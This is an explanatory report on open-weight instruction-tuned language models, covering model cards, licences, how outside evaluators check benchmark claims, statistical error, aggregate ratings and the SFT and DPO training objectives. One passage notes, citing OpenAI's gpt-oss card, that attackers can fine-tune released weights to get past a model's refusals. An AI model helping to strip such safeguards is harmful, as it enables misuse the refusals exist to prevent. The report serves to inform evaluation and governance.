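# What developers disclose about open-weight instruction-tuned language models, and what has been independently checked

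## Open weights, instruction tuning and the model card

An open-weight language model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download and run. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States publish such models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. The files come with a model card, in which the developer describes the model and reports its test scores. The research institute Epoch AI reports on its *Open-weight models* page that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average between January and May 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months as of October.

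### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights are the numbers that, given the tokens so far, produce a probability for every token that could come next. If θ stands for all the weights together, the probability that the model assigns to a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is a product of such steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁; θ) × p(x₂ | x₁; θ) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

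To write, the software picks a token from the current distribution, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Developers train a base model by adjusting θ until the model assigns high probability to very large amounts of real text. This does not teach the model that a request calls for a reply. Given the prompt "Name three rivers in France.", a base model may well continue with "Name three mountains in Spain. Name three lakes in Italy.", since lines like the prompt often come from worksheets, where more questions follow. An instruction-tuned model would more likely answer "The Loire, the Seine and the Rhône." Both models run the same kind of calculation, but the developer has changed θ in the second through post-training. This includes further training on example answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, as well as reinforcement learning, which rewards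 success at a task.

Post-training can change a model's performance considerably. In the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. By Z.ai's figures, the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of command-line tasks for coding agents, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The score on CyberGym, in which the model looks for security vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2 to 84.5. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is likewise Kimi K3 with much more post-training. A new version may therefore be an old base model with different post-training, and tests of one version don't reliably predict how the next will behave.

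### Open weights, open source and access through a service

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between "open-weight" and "open-source" models, terms people often use interchangeably. Developers of most open models publish the weights but keep the training code and data private, which makes the models open-weight. An open-source model also comes with its code and data. An outsider with only the weights can run and alter the model, but cannot look up whether a benchmark's questions were in its training data.

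Even developers use "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3 an "open-weights model" in its card and claims "open-source SOTA" (state of the art) for it in the next sentence. According to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*, the Shanghai company MiniMax plans to "open-source the model weights" of its new flagship, which describes an open-weight release. In Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, a talk on how developers use the idea of openness, the speaker guessed that a roomful of people would give a dozen different definitions of "open AI".

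The alternative to both is access through a service. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the user sends text through a web page or an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. Someone who has the weights can do things this user cannot, such as inspecting them (reading the parameters and the intermediate values they produce on a given prompt) and retraining the model on new examples.

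A downloader can also quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each would fill about 1.5 terabytes. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a German news article on the release, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes. That is a little over two bits per parameter, so the figure presumably refers to a heavily quantised copy. Hugging Face counts 37 quantised versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones. Some firms modify models commercially. Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company, says in a press release that it removes parameters from GLM models, tunes them for particular chips, compares the result with the original and fine-tunes it. It says it then distributes the derivative under its own licence where the original licence permits.

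Finally, people who download a model can keep it permanently. DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that from 14 September it would route all API requests for its flagship V4 Pro to the newer V4.1-Flash, until a V4.1-Pro came out. Downloaded copies of V4 Pro did not change. This permanence is useful to testers, who can rerun an experiment on the same weights years later, and to companies that build on a model. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives the example of the bank Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers program with GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

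The main safety problem with open weights is that developers lose control of a model once they release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) points out that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A company that hosts a model can cut off abusive customers and filter inputs and outputs, but people who download the weights have to build their own filters.

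### The documents around a release

Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. After they moved to Hugging Face, the platform adopted it, according to Chae and colleagues. The card there is the README file shown on a model's page. It is written in Markdown, a simple formatting language for text, and begins with metadata in YAML, a format of fields and values that software can read. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues explain in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) that Hugging Face uses this metadata for the tags by which users search the site. The tags on the page for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Z.ai model, include text generation, English, Chinese and an MIT licence.

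Developers can write almost anything below the header. Hugging Face offers a guided template that, according to Chakraborti and colleagues, encourages developers to choose suitable tests, report the results and probe for limitations, vulnerabilities and biases. But the parts on bias, risks and limitations are optional. In an internal Hugging Face study that Chakraborti and colleagues cite, respondents found the risk section the longest and hardest to complete. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a card of some kind in January 2026, so the existence of a card is weak evidence of how much a developer has disclosed.

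A technical report is longer than a model card and covers the architecture, training and experiments. The report cited in a model's card may not be about that model. In GLM-5.3's card, Z.ai asks readers to cite "our technical report", but the reference is to *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a paper named after an earlier model in the family. DeepSeek published a report for V4.1-Flash itself.

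A system card covers a model together with the filters, monitoring and other protections that the company runs around it. OpenAI says it called the gpt-oss document a model card instead because other people will build gpt-oss into many different systems and make their own decisions about safety. OpenAI adds that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. The safety results in a closed model's system card and an open model's model card may therefore describe different things, even when the tests have the same name.

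MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, let people use, modify and redistribute a model for nearly any purpose. Several developers have recently switched to their own licences. Xataka reports that Z.ai dropped MIT for GLM-5.3 to require a security review from providers with revenue above 10 billion dollars. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in K3.1 Pro's licence. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name in its interface. Small users are free to modify and redistribute the model.

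An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with a model, such as building weapons. Chae and colleagues found one for only 106 of their 500 models, and they doubt that many such policies are legally binding. A developer can write the policy into the licence, as Meta does for its Llama models. If it instead publishes the policy beside a permissive licence, the two conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use and does not require the user to accept anything, so a separate list of prohibitions has little legal basis. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, which by this argument is closer to a statement of OpenAI's wishes than to a contract. The argument mainly concerns US law, and there is no settled precedent on whether copyright, the basis of these licences, covers model weights.

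### A typical card from top to bottom

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a good example of a current model card. It opens with a short introduction, followed by an architecture table. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The table lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 per token, plus two that every token uses. The model therefore has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion active per token, under 4% of the whole. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active figure largely determines how much computation each token requires. Even with the 4-bit weights Moonshot trained it to use, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. The table also gives the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model accepts at once, as 1,048,576.

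The benchmark table comes next and compares Kimi K3 with four closed models and GLM-5.2. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, took other scores from public leaderboards or from testing firms such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and copied several of GLM-5.2's scores from Z.ai's own announcement.

The footnotes matter because they give the source and settings of each score. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own harness (the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools) and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's harness. The reported scores differ much more on AutomationBench, a test for agents. Moonshot reports 30.8 for Kimi K3, while Z.ai reports 46.7 for the same model in its card for GLM-5.3. For GLM-5.2, Moonshot reports 12.9 and Z.ai reports 26.2. According to the footnotes, Moonshot used a public subset of 600 tasks, while Z.ai used version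 1.0.6 of the test, which fixes a fault in how it handled empty values. The two companies' scores are therefore not directly comparable, though it is unclear whether these differences account for the whole gap.

Deployment instructions affect test results. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, at one of three levels of effort, with the highest as the default. In a conversation, the prompt must include its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier answers, because Moonshot trained it that way. Z.ai tells anyone who wants to reproduce GLM-5.3's scores to leave the effort at its maximum. A tester who overlooks such instructions may get lower scores than the developer reported.

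The card ends with Moonshot's own licence and a contact address. It has no section on training data, risks or limitations.

### The main models

| Developer | Model | Release | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | by July 2026 | 753B | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | announced 14 August 2026, weights 28 August | 753B | Z.ai's own |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | summer 2026 | 2.8T, 104B active | Kimi K3 License |
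| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | service 23 October 2026, weights 4 November | 2.8T, about 104B active | Moonshot's own |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552B, 8B active for input and 16B for output | MIT |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | about 120B and 20B, going by the names | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |

The licence information for V4.1-Flash comes from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts ...*, a VentureBeat article on the launch. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the older flagship, was available by August 2026, when Z.ai included it in GLM-5.3's benchmark table. DeepSeek released what it called a minor update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

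Two newer flagship models did not yet have published weights in early December 2026, though their developers planned to release them. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, on 23 November and intends to publish the weights once it has finished its safety work. Xataka notes that the company has set no date. MiniMax launched M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters and 66 billion active, on 3 December. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), the company hopes to release the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews by its own staff and by third parties. Until the weights are released, outsiders can test either model only through a service, on whatever version the company chooses to run. Alibaba did publish the weights of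 a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December.

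## What it takes to verify a developer's claim

A score in a model card is a claim about one model on one test under particular settings. Five terms describe how far people outside the company have checked it:

- Developer-reported: the model's maker has published the score. Nearly every number in a card starts out this way.
- Reproduced: an outsider has run the same test under similar settings and got the same score, allowing for chance.
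- Independently measured on another test: an outsider has run a different test of the same ability. The result can make the claim more or less believable, but it can't confirm the number.
- Contradicted: an outsider's result conflicts with the claim by more than chance or a difference in settings would explain.
- Untested: no outsider has published a result that bears on the claim.

A developer-reported score is also untested until somebody outside the company publishes evidence relevant to it. An untested score may still be correct, as there are few outside evaluators and they rerun only a small part of any model card. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, reran two of Z.ai's published scores for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which came out about three weeks after the model. CAISI reports that it reproduced both scores, which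 were on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It chose them to check that its own copy of the model was working properly, so the fact that it didn't rerun Z.ai's other scores is no evidence against them.

Grades apply to individual claims, so one model can have claims of every grade. For example, GLM-5.2's science score has been reproduced, but CAISI's own software test counts against Z.ai's claim that the model codes about as well as recent Claude models.

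### The argument for open weights

Open weights ought to make claims easier to check than a closed model's. The argument has four premises:

1. The weights that outsiders download are the weights that the developer scored.
2. Outsiders know the settings the developer used.
3. Outsiders can afford the hardware.
4. Outsiders can get the test, and its answers were not in the model's training data.

If all four hold, anyone can rerun the developer's test, and a large difference in the result means the developer's number is wrong or misleading.

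Testers depend much more on the developer when a model is closed than when its weights are open, because they can't see which version they are testing or what filters surround it. CAISI measured the full capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using non-public versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, as any other laboratory with enough hardware could do.

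### Are the tested weights the released weights?

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is the best-known case in which the model a developer tested was not the one it released. The website LMArena rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Ahmed Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a rating of 1417. This rating put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, apparently a repost of an article from The Verge.

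The experimental version of Maverick was not the one people could download. In a response reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the Hugging Face version to its site and changed its rules for developers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

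The fall of thirty places could reflect a small drop in rating, since the differences in score between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder. The released model also did better on other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index of capability benchmarks, which measure something different from voters' preferences. Meta's statement was true of the experimental version, but the LMArena result contradicts it as a claim about the downloadable weights, which is how many readers would have taken it. Outsiders could find this out only because Meta had released weights for LMArena to test.

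A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets two testers confirm that they have the same weights, but to check whether the developer's scores came from those weights, they have to rerun the test.

An outside evaluation can also raise the question of whether the tested model matches the downloadable one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. At that point, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). The results therefore describe the model before the weights came out. They most likely hold for the downloadable model too, but rerunning the evaluation on the public weights would settle whether they do.

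### How settings change the score

CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence level. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with the prompt on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. A tester who left the prompt out might have got between about 89% and 94%, and could easily have concluded that Z.ai exaggerates.

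Numerical precision is another setting. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 with 16 bits per weight, but CAISI ran the 8-bit version, called FP8, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. Quantisation can lower a model's performance, which is one reason CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 scores first. This check is reassuring for short questions of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that take the model hundreds of steps, where small errors have more chances to accumulate.

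Most users rent a model from a hosting company and never see these choices. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through a number of hosts on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 32 runs per host and reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the median scores:

| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
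|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

These companies all said they were selling access to the same model. On 30 problems, a score of 93.3% means 28 right answers and 36.7% means 11. A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's low score to an old version of vLLM, the program that ran the model. That version ignored requests for high reasoning effort, so the model answered every question at medium effort. CompactifAI sells compressed models, and Willison thinks compression helps explain its result, although it claimed in a press release that its models "retain original accuracy". He had no explanation for Amazon's score.

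OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code repository so hosts can check whether they have set up the model correctly. Willison points out that tool use is especially easy to break. A model learns one exact format for calling tools, and a host that departs from it slightly can get erratic results that are hard to diagnose. Testing a host is also harder than testing ordinary software, because a language model may give different answers to the same input even when the host has turned off random sampling.

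A low score from an outsider may therefore mean that the developer's claim is wrong or that the outsider ran the model badly. CAISI first reproduces a published score, which is a good way to tell the two apart because a badly configured model would probably fail that check too.

Developers can make their claims easier to verify by stating the evaluation settings. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) surveyed research on evaluation for *EvalCards* and found that reports of results often leave out the metric, the prompting method or the ability that the benchmark should measure. The details that are reported may be scattered across a paper, a model card, a code repository and a blog post. *EvalCards* proposes putting a short standard table, the EvalCard, wherever people get the model. Each row gives an ability, its benchmark, the metric, the zero-shot score (with no worked examples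 in the prompt) and the score with any other prompting method. The sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists 85.1 on the GSM-8K mathematics test with eight worked examples and marks the zero-shot score as not available. Safety results go in a separate part of the card.

Filling in an EvalCard would take developers little work, since they have usually run the tests already. But the card has no required field for numerical precision, the hosting software, the harness or the token budget. Azure's mistake would not have shown up on an EvalCard unless somebody had mentioned the software in the free-text footnotes. The missing fields are probably the ones that matter most for models that act as agents.

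### Who can afford to check

Even in FP8, GLM-5.2's weights fill about 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips that CAISI rented, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester needs at least six H200s to hold the weights, plus memory for the text the model is working on. Moonshot calls Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It fills 1.4 terabytes and needs about ten H200s. Krywko reports that even Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. University groups can rent such machines for a few days, but very few individuals can.

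The test itself may be fairly cheap for someone who pays a host by the token. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each of 489 tasks. The weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens at a fraction, roughly in line with their cost. A model that used the whole allowance on every task would use about 245 million weighted tokens, which would cost around $850 at DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro of $3.48 per million output tokens.

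Longer agentic tests take more compute. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated network attack and allowed up to 100 million tokens for each, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The affordable way to test a large open model is through a host, which means giving up control of the settings. Testers with private questions also have to choose the host carefully, so that the developer doesn't see the questions. One such private test is WeirdML, which covers machine-learning programming. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the WeirdML team on the forum LessWrong, says that the team, Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR use third-party hosts that promise not to keep any data. It also acknowledges that a subtly faulty host could make open models look worse than they are.

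### Results that other people submit

Most readers won't run tests themselves and will rely on scores that others have posted. Hugging Face lets people other than the developer add scores to a model's page. A user writes the score in a results file and submits it through a pull request, which is a proposed change to someone else's files. The submitter can link to evidence, such as the logs of the run. The page can show the score with a "community" label before the developer has accepted it, and the developer can hide the score by closing the pull request.

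Hugging Face does not rerun these tests. It gives a separate "verified" label to evaluations run on its own computing service with Inspect, an open-source testing program from UK AISI. If a community score has no logs, readers have to trust the person who posted it. If the logs are posted, other people can check them for wrong settings or badly graded answers, but someone has to do that work.

Many well-known leaderboards have the same weakness. An appendix to *How far behind are open models* identifies who ran the tests for 17 benchmarks. For six of them, including GPQA Diamond, one independent party ran every model in the same way. Another seven come close but have some defect, such as settings that differ between models. The other four, including Terminal-Bench, consist largely of scores that developers or users submitted. Terminal-Bench submitters also choose their own harness. Claude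 Opus 4.7 wrote the appendix and the human authors only lightly edited it, so its classification of any one benchmark is worth checking before relying on it.

### Public tests and private tests

It is hard to find a test that outsiders can rerun and that the developer hasn't trained or tuned the model on. Anyone can rerun a public test, but its questions and answers may end up in training data. The developer may also have tuned the model against it by trying different changes and keeping those that raise the score. Keeping the test private makes leaks unlikely, but then outsiders can't rerun it and have to trust its owner.

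Open weights don't help much in checking whether a model saw a benchmark's answers during training, because the training data usually stays private. Reproducing the score doesn't help either, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score no matter who runs the test.

Outsiders can compare a model's results on public and private tests. *How far behind are open models* does this with about 110 data points. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The authors infer that developers of open models filter out test data less thoroughly, tune more towards public tests, or both.

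That is a plausible explanation, but the public and private benchmarks also measure different abilities. For instance, all three reasoning tests in the analysis are private, and reasoning had the largest gap. Some of the private tests may also have leaked to closed developers, which would make the gap look larger than it is. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the owners of ARC-AGI have to send questions to companies' services to test closed models. The comparison is good evidence that public scores make open models as a group look better than they are, but it doesn't show that any particular score is inflated.

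### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and with different tasks of the same kind the model would have scored a little differently. If n is the number of tasks and p is the share that the model solves, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's test. The standard error is √(0.753 × 0.247 / 489) ≈ 0.0195, or about 2 percentage points, which matches the 75.3 ± 2.0 that CAISI reports. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 71.5% to 79.1%, so an outsider's rerun that scored 73% would be consistent with CAISI's result.

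CAISI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.6 ± 2.8 on the same test, 1.7 points below GLM-5.2. The standard error of that difference is √(2.0² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.4 points, twice the difference itself, so the two scores don't show which model is better at the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 ± 1.5, almost 12 points above GLM-5.2, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro task by task could be more precise, because both faced the same easy and hard tasks, but readers would need the individual results.

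Small tests are much noisier. For a model that solves 90% of 30 problems, the standard error is about 5.5 points. Running the model 32 times on the same problems, as Artificial Analysis did, averages out the variation between runs but not the error from having those particular 30 problems. Which of these errors a "±" should cover depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis.

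The standard error also does not cover differences in settings. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software faults into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 ± 0.9 on 8 July. The Decoder reports a score of 24.4 from the joint evaluation with UK AISI two weeks later. If the second score is about as precise as the first, the gap is more than two standard errors, so a difference in setup is a more likely explanation than chance. CAISI also says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget.

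### CAISI's aggregate scale

CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into one rating. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing, where it estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. CAISI (2026) describes it in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that appeared on 1 May. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

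pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is one half. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because it estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models tested on partly different sets of tasks.

The odds of success are the probability of solving a task divided by the probability of failing it. Under this formula they equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). For two models on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds. A difference of D points then multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400), so a 200-point difference multiplies them by a little over three.

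In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61% of the time. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 is therefore wrong to describe ten times the odds as ten times the probability.

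The formula reduces each model's ability to a single rating. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at finding security faults gets a rating somewhere in between, which predicts neither result well. The rating also depends on which tests CAISI includes and how much weight it gives them.

### Eight months or four

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. Epoch AI published its four-month average later the same month. Both organisations use similar methods to combine many benchmarks into one rating. Several differences account for much of the gap between the two figures.

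CAISI and Epoch measured different things. CAISI evaluated one model, V4 Pro, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Its table of models has no overall score for V4 Pro, so the four-month figure is not an estimate for that model.

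They also count the months differently. Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. It resamples its benchmark data many times and counts the open model as caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This threshold favors open models. Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

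How far behind a model appears also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was eight months behind counting from the release of GPT-5, which it had matched, and five months behind counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had yet to match. CAISI used the first method in its comparison with GPT-5, and Epoch uses the second.

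Finally, CAISI included private tests, while Epoch needs models with many public results. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests. It may also be too low because closed developers don't always release their best models.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, make the most detailed criticism of CAISI's method. They argue that three of the nine benchmarks explain V4 Pro's low rating. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security puzzles, and estimated the rest. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, is CAISI's own private test. And CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's results make it possible to check how much depends on these three:

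| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (partly estimated for V4 Pro) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
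| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Brand and Lambert are right that the three disputed tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, matter a great deal. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the other six, yet its overall rating is 199 points lower. The weighting adds to the effect because CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only one of these nine tests in their area. Counting only these nine, those two get a fifth of the weight each and PortBench gets a tenth, so the three together get half.

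CAISI's conclusion may still be right. The six remaining tests are all public, so developers could have tuned their models to them. Every model in the table scores above 90% on the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. CAISI also says it committed to the set of benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results. The different scoring of ARC-AGI-2 seems to have lowered the US models' scores too. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models*, the official figures are about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both about six points above CAISI's. The partial run on CTF-Archive-Diamond is harder to defend, because readers can't tell how representative the subset was. In CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 two months later, V4 Pro's score on this test was still an estimate, and ARC-AGI-2 no longer appeared.

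Brand and Lambert also object to the simple harness that CAISI and other evaluators use, since developers train their models to work in more elaborate ones. CAISI says it gave every model the same harness and token budget to make the results comparable. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it may underestimate what each can do for a user with better tools. It is unknown whether it underestimates open models more than closed ones. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in capability, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

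The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant. But the LessWrong analysis, which has no connection with CAISI, also found that the gap between open and closed models had grown since January 2025, and its estimate of the gap on private tests was as large as CAISI's. CAISI's choice of tests may be biased, but its result is not an outlier among evaluators who use private tests.

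The same disagreement recurred over GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal analysis of Artificial Analysis's index, matched it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that any single figure hides which abilities the models have. CAISI's own report supports his argument, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old, on the report's separate scale for cyber tasks.

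## What developers disclose about instruction tuning

Developers usually turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one in three stages. They train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks where software can grade the model's attempts. The methods are public and fairly standard, so developers differ mainly in how much they disclose about the data.

### Supervised fine-tuning

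In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to give those responses high probability. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of the response, training tries to reduce the loss

L_SFT(θ) = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)]

The sum covers only the response. The model reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it, because it is meant to answer questions rather than write them. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77. The second token contributes most of the loss, so training changes the model's prediction for that token the most.

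Developers can also leave parts of a response out of the loss. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5* (2026), which it also cites for its later models, that it keeps the mistakes in recorded agent runs but excludes them from the loss. The model then learns to recover from an error without learning to make it.

### Preference training

For preference training, the developer needs a prompt with two responses, one chosen (y_c) and one rejected (y_r). A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

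L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(β × [log (p(y_c | x; θ) / p(y_c | x; θ_ref)) − log (p(y_r | x; θ) / p(y_r | x; θ_ref))])

Here θ_ref is a frozen copy of the weights from before this stage, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss falls as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows. At the start θ equals θ_ref, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the bracket becomes 10 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31.

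In DPO, only the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters, so it can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen responses would make it worse. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit, reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that further SFT on reasoning written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made its model worse. DPO improved the model's reasoning when Ai2 used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones and those of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones.

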